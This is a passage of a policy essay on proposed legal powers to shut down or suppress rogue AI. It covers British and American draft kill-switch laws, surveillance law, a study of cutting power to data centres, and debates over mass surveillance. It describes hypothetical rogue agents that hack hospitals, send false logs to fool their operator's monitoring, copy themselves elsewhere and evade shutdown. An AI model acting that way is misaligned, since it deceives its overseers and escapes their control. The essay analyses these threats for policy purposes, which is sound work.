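Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament a report explaining the reasons and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. But NC12 does not require a vote, and the shutdown would continue whatever members said.

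Other parts of the clause would apply at all times. Data centres that train or run AI would have to hold regular emergency exercises, maintain secure communication channels for the minister and install equipment that allows the government to have them shut down. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The government would also have to publish a report every six months on the actual and potential causes of AI emergencies, including cyberattacks by autonomous systems and AI that escapes human oversight. Nothing in the clause ends that duty, and the reports need not consider whether the powers are still necessary or what burdens they impose.

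Failing to meet any of the equipment or exercise requirements would be an offence. The regulations could let the minister act on a reasonable belief that someone was committing such an offence or "may be about to" commit one, and the permitted actions include closing premises and turning off systems. The careful definition of catastrophic risk limits only the main shutdown power, so as drafted, a minister could close a data centre without any emergency because its operator had not held an exercise.

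An operator could ask the High Court to cancel or change the minister's use of the enforcement powers, such as closing premises, and the court could order compensation. The clause does not mention the original shutdown order. The operator could still challenge that order through judicial review, the ordinary procedure for contesting ministers' decisions, but English courts seldom award money in such cases.

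### The House of Lords version

Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs considered NC12 on 16 June, but they did not add it to the bill. The Commons then passed the bill at its third reading without a vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the clause in the House of Lords with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. Their version appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which covers amendments tabled up to 26 August. Their amendment extends the duties from data centres to companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale. It also adds a penalty of up to two years in prison, which NC12 had left out.

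Adding the new penalty provision left incorrect cross-references in the Lords text. The operator's right to receive notice and apply to the High Court refers to the subsection on prison sentences instead of the one on closing premises. The court's power to cancel a requirement or order compensation also cites the wrong subsection. A judge might well read the clause as intended, and its drafters could correct it in minutes, but the errors affect the only provisions that protect people subject to the power.

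Peers also proposed ways to act before an emergency. Kidron wanted providers of certain AI products to prove that their products could not cross "red lines", such as evading shutdown or copying themselves in ways that endanger data. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would have to approve each product before anyone in Britain could use it. Another amendment from Clement-Jones would let the institute inspect advanced systems and suspend those that failed its safety standards. Both proposals are closer to licensing than to emergency powers, and they regulate companies without searching anyone's machines.

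Under the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, monitoring would start earlier still, with "precursors" to superintelligence. Because precursors come before the danger, this monitoring would have to run continuously, not just in an emergency.

### The government's refusal and its own clause

On 11 September 2026 the government rejected the kill switch. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes its main reason, that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson added that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government also argued that companies were responsible for making their products safe, that the AI Security Institute was preparing for emerging risks, and that the bill would already improve the security of data centres. It remained open to "targeted interventions" if these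 were proportionate.

The point about other countries is a good argument against expecting a British switch to end a global threat, but it is a weaker answer to Clement-Jones's argument that the government lacks a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. Such an order could reach a rogue system running in a British data centre whatever happened abroad. Critics quoted in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) accepted the aim but also wanted British firms to depend less on foreign technology.

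A month later the government was more open to new legislation, though not to the kill switch. On 12 October it announced that it would explore strengthening the bill and look at how organisations could report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, told IT Pro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power and no timetable.

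The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to establish how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details left to later regulations. Miller describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, sees very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. She argues that a developer could come within the bill just because an energy company used its model, and fears that developers will delay releases in Britain as a result.

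Both descriptions could be accurate if the clause states a modest purpose and leaves the powers to be set by regulations. When MPs debated the bill again in late November, Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the AI clause would cover. He replied that he might have to write to her, according to Miller. That reply did not show Parliament how far the powers would extend.

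So the government rejected a kill switch that it would seldom use and proposed a power to collect information that it could use after any qualifying incident. A shutdown would be far worse for the companies involved, but the power to collect information may matter more to the people whose data pass through their systems. That power also drew much less public attention.

### Laws that already reach data centres

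Congress gave American agencies access to data centres in April 2024, when it renewed Section 702. A year earlier, an appeals court had upheld a ruling that one company, identified in press reports as a data centre, did not have to comply with the government's directives because it did not fit the legal definition of a communications provider. The renewal widened that definition to cover almost any service provider with access to communications equipment, but exempted places such as homes, hotels and restaurants.

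The new wording, read literally, could also cover a landlord or a cleaning firm whose staff can reach an office's servers. The Justice Department promised to apply it only to the kind of company in the court case, but a later administration would not be bound by that promise. The provision lapsed with the rest of Section 702, though existing directives remain in force for now.

Section 702 would be of limited help against a rogue AI. It allows only foreigners abroad to be targeted, and an AI system acting for nobody probably does not count as one. It might help if a foreign government or criminal group was running the system. Using it to search generally for copies of an AI would require Congress to change the definition of a target, as it changed the definition of a provider in 2024.

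In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep records such as names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. Companies would have to ask every customer some questions, since they cannot otherwise tell which ones are foreign. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that might be useful for cyberattacks. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had called for those reports, which makes the legal basis for that part of the proposal uncertain.

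The legal basis for the identity checks is a national emergency that President Obama declared in April 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. Presidents have renewed it since. The emergency would thus support a standing register of people who rent computers, which the government could also consult when looking for rogue AI. Nobody had that use in mind in 2015, and Congress has not voted on it. The rule's sponsors could fairly call it a small step, because hackers rent servers and an escaped AI might too.

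### The intelligence director and the Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported. The administration now calls advanced AI "super intelligence". The force soon called on AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and to repair any harm, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). On 16 October three federal agencies, including the NSA, published ten practices for companies to follow when an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction during training or evaluation.

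All of this is voluntary, but the director's combination of roles matters for civil liberties. The director already helps to authorise Section 702 surveillance and, under Lieu's bill, would also advise on shutdown orders. The arrangement has practical reasons behind it, since intelligence agencies may be the first to notice a rogue system abroad. But Congress and the courts had trouble finding out how those agencies used Section 702, and reports about AI incidents would go to an office with the same habits of secrecy.

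### Why the authorities could not simply cut the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper published on 28 October, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could currently stop a rogue AI in an American data centre by cutting off its electricity quickly and lawfully. Officials might not know where the system was running. Backup generators might keep it going, as they did in two recent events when data centres lost their connection to the grid. It is also unclear who has the legal authority to order a shutdown. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court, which takes time.

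Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six steps, because it is the least precise and most costly. Much of what those steps involve is missing from both the American and British drafts.

| Step | Why it might fail | Would either draft help? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | The American bill requires companies to report known incidents within 15 days |
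| Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about | Only if someone can identify the accounts |
| Have the developer shut down the model | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control | The American bill, for systems the company controls |
| Have the data centre shut down | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | The British amendment |
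| Force networks to disconnect it | Many private companies must act, and one missed route is enough | No |
| Cut the electricity | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses machines abroad | No |

The paper's example is a moderately dangerous system, not one that threatens civilisation. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

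The AI Kill Switch Act would be hard to apply to this case. The firm running the agent would probably earn far less than $500 million from it, so the act would not cover the firm. The company that built the original model would be large enough, but under the licence it has no control over the adapted version. The British amendment would work better, because the minister could give an order directly to the data centre, and the operator would already have installed and tested the necessary equipment. The shutdown would also affect all the other customers, unless the equipment could isolate one tenant.

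Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly set themselves up elsewhere. They think some agents can already move rapidly to almost any device, and shutting down the machine they run on is unlikely to stop those. They also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. A government that took this criticism seriously would want to know in advance where capable models were running, who rented the machines and which accounts each agent held. Making a shutdown power effective would therefore require much of the monitoring that the proposals leave out.

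### The drafts against six safeguards

The table compares the drafts with six safeguards that could limit an emergency power.

| Safeguard | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 | House of Lords version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | No, most of the listed incidents require no harm | Yes for the main power, no for the enforcement powers | Same as NC12 |
| Time limit | None for an order or for the act | None for a shutdown or for the power | None for a shutdown or for the power |
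| Renewal vote | None | None, only a debate after each use | None, only a debate after each use |
| Court review | Yes for the company, none for suspended users | Yes for enforcement action; ordinary judicial review for the shutdown itself | Intended, but the clause cites the wrong subsections |
| Publication | Report to Congress, with no deadline and no duty to publish | Report to Parliament within seven days | Report to Parliament within seven days |
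| Compensation | None | The High Court may order it after enforcement action | Intended, but with the same drafting error |

The British drafts are stronger on publication and compensation, while the American bill gives a company a clearer route to challenge the shutdown order itself in court. None of the three has an end date. By contrast, the powers that Parliament rushed through after the Birmingham bombings needed a vote every six months to stay in force. The 2026 drafts proposed permanent powers from the start, although they were written with more time and without a comparable death toll.

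## Whether rogue-AI suppression would entrench itself

A law with no end date can still fall out of use if nobody depends on it. Counterterrorism powers lasted because nobody could declare the threat over, organisations gained from managing it, the data proved useful for other purposes, and secrecy hid the results. All four conditions could recur in a regime for suppressing rogue AI. No such regime exists, so this is a forecast, and some parts of it are much more likely to be right than others.

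### A threat with no last copy

The safest prediction is that suppression would have no end date, since nobody could prove that the last rogue copy was gone. New escapes could also renew the threat, probably with more capable models each time.

The threat from an escaped model is easier to measure than the threat from terrorism. Engineers who captured a copy could run it in a sealed replica of an ordinary network, measure the damage, and repeat the test each year as defences improved. An escaped model stays about as capable as it was unless it can retrain itself or get better tools, so a copy that was dangerous in one year might be only a nuisance three years later. Legislators could therefore grant search powers against one named model and end them once it could no longer do serious damage in an agreed test. But a minister facing the first attack by a new model would want powers that covered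 every model, and none of the 2026 drafts ties its powers to a particular one.

Hardware could entrench the regime more firmly than any statute could. If chips needed the renewable licences that Ansari describes, a legislature that abolished the licensing authority without first unlocking the chips would disable much of the computing that AI companies and their customers rely on. The authority could issue a final licence that never expired, but only if the chips' designers had allowed for one. Replacing the chips would take years, just as introducing them would. Counterterrorism powers did not create this kind of dependence, and telephones kept working when Section 215 lapsed.

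### Who would gain

Security agencies would gain a new mission, and in the United States the director of national intelligence already leads the government's force for advanced AI. Companies that sell monitoring software would gain customers legally required to buy it.

A new mission does not always bring money, however. Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, cites export controls on AI chips in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The controls had support from both parties in Congress, but the bureau that enforces them never received enough funding and relied on outdated computer systems. An underfunded office might do less monitoring, or it might collect data in bulk because it could not afford investigators, so the effect on liberty is hard to predict.

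Large AI companies could gain if smaller rivals had to meet the same requirements. If identity checks, activity logs and a tested off-switch cost 20 million dollars a year, they would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company earning 20 billion, and 20 per cent at one earning 100 million. The American kill-switch bill avoids this at first by exempting companies whose revenue from a system is less than 500 million dollars.

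Rules that exempt smaller firms could eventually cover them. Ball warns that a threshold set at today's most advanced models will cover far more models later, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. His warning applies to thresholds that count computing operations. If the threshold is in dollars, like the bill's $100 million for development, equally dangerous models will cost less than that as computing gets cheaper. They would then fall outside the law, giving the government a reason to lower the threshold.

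Ball also points out that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. He is at least as concerned about other industries. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all have reasons to slow AI down, and a central regulator would give them one place to lobby.

Suppressing rogue AI would hurt many companies, which is an important difference from counterterrorism. Cloud firms and chip makers would risk losing customers and trade secrets, and they can afford to sue. The people whose telephone records the NSA collected did not know about the collection. But companies protect their customers only when it suits them, and a cloud firm might accept a rule that kept its own models confidential but exposed its customers' records.

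A company that resists government surveillance can also lose government business. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, partly over the use of Anthropic's AI for domestic surveillance. The Pentagon said its guidelines already prohibited mass surveillance by the military. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Anthropic sued.

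Some organisations would therefore probably profit from a lasting threat, but it is much less certain that they would be strong enough to keep the regime going.

### Cheap analysis and new suspects

If the regime collected information about people, that data would probably be reused, as it was under earlier regimes, and AI would make reuse easier. Mass surveillance used to require a large staff, as in East Germany. Even when computers collected the data, people usually had to read it.

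Language models remove much of that work. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) cites research in which a model learned to sort text from only a few examples, and a warning that governments could use this ability to identify political dissent. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human-rights protests on social media, and it attributed the accounts to China. Automated scoring of whole populations predates ChatGPT. An NSA programme called SKYNET analysed the communications metadata of 55 million people to estimate who might have links to terrorism.

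FBI staff searched Section 702 data far less when they had to take an extra step to do so. Cheap AI makes searching easier, because an official with a new question would not need a team to answer it. A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would ban AI-aided mass surveillance of Americans, according to BGR. Such a ban would limit what agencies do with data they already hold, which is where cheap analysis makes the most difference.

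The people under suspicion would be different. An AI model has no religion or ancestry, so the profiling that New York police practised on Muslims would make little sense as a way to find one. This is a real but partial gain for liberty, because the proposed American identity checks single out foreign cloud customers, and a rule aimed at customers with links to China would affect many people of Chinese descent. Suspicion could also fall on innocent people because of their technical work or habits, including AI researchers, people who use anonymity tools, and anyone who runs powerful computers at home.

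### Secrecy against an adversary that reads

Agencies would have a better argument for secrecy than they had in counterterrorism. A rogue AI could read any published description of how investigators find its copies, then change how all of them behave within hours. Officials could use the same argument to withhold error rates, legal rulings and the number of innocent people affected.

Outside researchers could also check the results by planting harmless test copies among ordinary workloads, running the detection software and publishing how many copies it found and how many lawful users it flagged. This would show whether the system worked without disclosing its methods. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board needed security clearances and classified case files to do an equivalent check on the collection of telephone records. But the tests would not show whom officials chose to investigate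 or cut off.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that kill-switch proposals leave it unclear who gives the order, what gets shut off and when an order is justified. If the orders were also secret, the public could not learn the answers from how the power was used. Agencies would very likely seek secrecy. How much secrecy they got would depend on whether legislators required independent tests and publication from the start.

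### Whether monitoring could stay on the chips

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who opposes building AI that surpasses humans, argues that strict limits need not involve mass surveillance. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he proposes worldwide caps on the computing used for AI. Checking compliance would require the cooperation of only "a handful of large companies", because so few make the necessary chips. Monitors would receive usage measurements but have no direct access to models or data, and anyone could inspect the monitoring software to confirm that it recorded nothing else.

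His scheme would be narrow at first. He would cap training at 10^27 operations and running speed at 10^20 operations a second, and require reports above 10^18 operations a second. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the reporting threshold corresponds to roughly 1,000 such chips and the speed cap to 100,000. Universities and small firms would seldom reach either level.

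A rogue copy on eight of those chips would not reach them either, since it would use less than 1 per cent of the computing that triggers a report. Aguirre's plan is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and it would do little to find smaller systems that had already escaped. It matters for suppression mainly because, if it worked, there would be fewer dangerous copies to look for.

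Aguirre also concedes that faster hardware would make smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips, subject to the caps. More efficient software might also require lower caps. The supply of chips may not stay so concentrated. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories making advanced chips in 2023, but warns that governments will not be able to rely on this concentration for much longer. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. If these changes continue, a government that relied on counting large clusters would have to accept less control or monitor more people.

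Ball thinks chip export controls show that governments respond to evasion by expanding the rules. American officials first described their policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning tight control of a few products. Smuggling and loopholes followed, and within about two years the rules covered data centres and advanced models around the world. But in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with the broadest of these rules, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The case is good evidence that evasion leads to broader controls, but weaker evidence that the broader controls are permanent.

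Ball has a more basic objection to monitoring inside the chip. He argues that a mechanism that examines computations for malicious use would be, at the least, "a government-mandated security vulnerability", and at worst a backdoor for watching all AI computing on those chips. He cites the Chinese hackers who broke into American telephone networks, partly through access that the law had required for police wiretaps. The objection is stronger in the case of rogue AI, because the adversary might be an expert hacker. A rogue system that gained control of the licences could switch off the chips its pursuers were using.

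His objection applies more to some designs than to others. A chip that reports only its location reveals far less than one that inspects its owner's work. Monitoring could stay narrow as long as dangerous systems needed many specialised chips and the monitors only counted those chips. Finding a copy of such a system on somebody's own computer would still mean inspecting the computer.

### Bostrom's case for extreme surveillance

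The best-known argument that a technology could justify such inspection is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a "black ball" would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

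That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone opposes. No authority can reliably solve the worst problems of cooperation between states. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

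Bostrom finds it plausible that if anyone could make a nuclear weapon from household materials, more than one person in a million would use one whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. States could not rely on punishing them afterwards, so they would have to stop every attempt in advance.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a hypothetical "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an official. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of global output.

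Bostrom argues that the chance of a black ball is one reason to build the capacity for mass surveillance, and that the reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. Many people read this as a recommendation, but he told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". In it, he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and gives no verdict on whether such surveillance would be good on balance. He accepts that it could protect despots, let a majority impose its beliefs and make people afraid to say anything unusual.

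His argument only partly fits suppression. Cameras around people's necks might catch someone helping a rogue AI, but they could not detect a program running on a rented server. More important, suppression means accepting that some copies survive. If a single copy could devastate civilisation, suppression would be the wrong response, however intense the surveillance. The extreme danger that justifies the Panopticon would be absent if a single copy could do only limited damage. The argument for intense surveillance is strongest between these extremes, where a few copies are tolerable but a large population of them would be catastrophic.

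Bostrom also allows that a period of vulnerability can end, for example when somebody invents an affordable defence. If no defence is possible, the vulnerability is permanent, and so is the case for surveillance. But he doubts that governments can safely wait for clear evidence before acting. The superpowers accepted for decades that nuclear war was a real danger and still managed only limited disarmament. This is a fair reason to prepare early, although preparing early means building surveillance powers before anyone can show how much of them is necessary.

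### When a large danger outweighs the cost

The argument that a big enough danger outweighs the loss of liberty is hard to dismiss. Privacy is worth little to people who have died in a catastrophe. But the comparison also has to include the harm that the regime itself could do. Suppression is worth having in a given year if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C* + *q* × *A*

Here *p* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe without the regime, *r* is the share of that risk the regime removes, and *L* is the loss from a catastrophe. The regime's ordinary yearly burden, including lost privacy, is *C*. The yearly chance that someone uses the regime to seize power is *q*, and the resulting loss is *A*.

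If *L* is enormous and *A* is small, suppression is clearly the better choice. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, explains why *A* may not be small. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI systems could replace these people and might be loyal to one person. A leader could use such systems to watch the population and to censor and target opponents. A small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems could also plan a coup, break into military computers or design weapons with few human helpers. It could then use AI to stay in power indefinitely.

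Forethought mostly discusses armies and AI companies, and AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, but a suppression regime would add to the danger it describes. Whoever controlled the regime would know where the world's AI computing was and could cut off rivals while keeping their own systems running. If the regime used AI programs to hunt rogue copies, those programs would already have permission to enter other people's machines. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI from several providers, forbid its use for partisan purposes and avoid a single central AI project. It makes an exception where centralisation is necessary to reduce other risks, and supporters of suppression would argue that rogue AI makes it necessary.

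If lasting tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe, *L* and *A* cancel out. Ignoring ordinary costs, the regime is then worth having only if *p* × *r* is greater than *q*. The size of the danger is no longer decisive, and how long the powers last becomes crucial.

Suppose, for illustration, that rogue AI poses a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe for ten years, and that a suppression regime halves that chance but adds a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of a takeover. In each of those years, the regime removes more risk than it adds. Over the decade, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 9.6 per cent to 4.9 per cent, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. If the danger then disappears but the powers remain, the cumulative risk of a takeover keeps growing. It exceeds the gain about 24 years after the regime began and reaches 9.5 per cent after 50. A regime can therefore be justified in every year of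 the danger and still do more harm than good if nobody ends it.

Suppression is justified only if the danger is substantial, the regime would remove much of it, less intrusive measures could not do the same, and misuse would be rare. Even a huge danger would not justify a regime that failed to reduce it. Nobody knows how far any of these conditions holds. The greatest doubt is about how much risk the regime would remove once copies had spread, as Vermeer and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge.

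### When a power for a great danger serves lesser ones

The main argument against suppression is that officials would use it for dangers that could never have justified it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, told Reason that the AI Kill Switch Act was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He gives no evidence of how often shutdown powers are misused. The record of counterterrorism gives his view some support, but how much depends on what information the regime collects.

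| What the regime would hold | Lesser purposes it would suit | Temptation to reuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of data-centre chips | Export controls, industrial policy | Low where individuals are concerned |
| Names and usage of cloud customers | Fraud and hacking cases, finding anonymous publishers | Considerable |
| Records of which machines exchange data | Tracing the contacts of any group | High |
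| Contents of machines and messages | Almost any investigation | Very high |
| Power to cut off accounts or chips | Copyright disputes, banned speech, pressure on foreign states | High, but the people cut off would notice |

Bostrom unintentionally supports this argument. In principle, he wants surveillance only to suppress acts that almost everyone strongly opposes. But he also expects the Panopticon to save money overall because police could use it against ordinary crime. A finance ministry that approved it on that basis would be counting on ordinary policing uses from the start.

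Reuse is not inevitable, though. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government once restricted encryption software exports, proposed mandatory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive decisions later reversed most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They contrast this with FBI surveillance, which grew after terrorists began using dynamite and which Americans accepted.

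The encryption case suggests that a power is easier to remove when it obstructs something many businesses need. Businesses would probably resist blanket restrictions on AI computing for the same reason. Quiet collection of customer records would not meet similar resistance, because it costs businesses little and most customers would never notice it.

Critics of suppression also have to show that the lesser uses would do serious harm. Using cloud records to catch a fraudster may be beneficial. The harm comes when officials can redirect the power without new approval, when the people affected cannot find out, and when the new targets include lawful speech or political opposition. All three happened with some counterterrorism powers. A regime that read private machines would give officials far more power to redirect than a registry that only counted chips.

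### How far resilience would reduce the need

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes resilience the main approach to catastrophic risk. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the source. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make matters worse.

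Their later essay defines an "extraordinary" intervention by three features: it acts before the expected harm occurs, restricts people not responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal government procedures. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. Searching private machines for rogue copies would restrict innocent owners from the first day. If the searches began before a catastrophe and relied on ministerial orders, they would have all three features.

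Kapoor and Narayanan also think that restricting access to AI gains little time, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, governments would have to license releases and restrict open models, then do the same for the next technology. The result would be "a permanent expansion of government powers". Similarly, once anyone could download a model as capable as an escaped one, removing copies of the escaped model would do much less to protect the public.

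The internet's early history is their main example of resilience. Worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and getting better at distributing repairs. Governments did not restrict access to computers in response. Programs that find flaws far faster than any human were freely available, but they helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems.

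If *n* copies of a rogue AI are active and each does an average amount of harm *h*, the total harm is *n* × *h*. Suppression reduces *n*, and resilience reduces *h*. If better defences halve the harm per copy, society can tolerate twice as many copies for the same total harm, so the authorities can leave more small machines alone. This assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of copies. If many copies working together can do something that none could do alone, resilience reduces the need for suppression by less.

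Resilience also involves some monitoring. A hospital needs software to detect intruders on its network, and laboratories that make synthetic DNA should screen their orders. But the hospital can keep the records of its own machines, and no central office has to hold everyone's. Network monitoring is much less dangerous to liberty when the network's owner does it.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the LessWrong forum, rejects the premise that AI resembles earlier technologies. Effects that start gradually may not stay gradual. But it accepts that Kapoor and Narayanan's policy conclusions may be right, and says strong defences matter even more if AI is abnormal. The case for resilience can therefore hold whether or not AI is a normal technology, but only if defenders improve quickly enough. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a reason to doubt that they will, since even a technology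 company could not keep the agents out.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies have weak defences, and that governments have done little about it. Improving these defences takes money from legislatures and cooperation among thousands of organisations, while a single official can issue an order to an AI company. Governments are therefore likely to neglect the defences until an attack makes a search power seem urgent, even though earlier spending would have made the search smaller.

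Some copies would still do harm without breaking into anything. An AI system could defraud people through ordinary messages, or earn money under a false identity and rent its own servers. Better identity checks and fraud controls would make this harder, but investigators would sometimes have to trace a particular copy. They could often start with a victim, a payment or a rented account and seek a warrant for the machines connected to it. That would be closer to an ordinary criminal investigation than to a constant search of everyone's computers. Such investigations would no longer be enough if copies spread faster than investigators could trace them.
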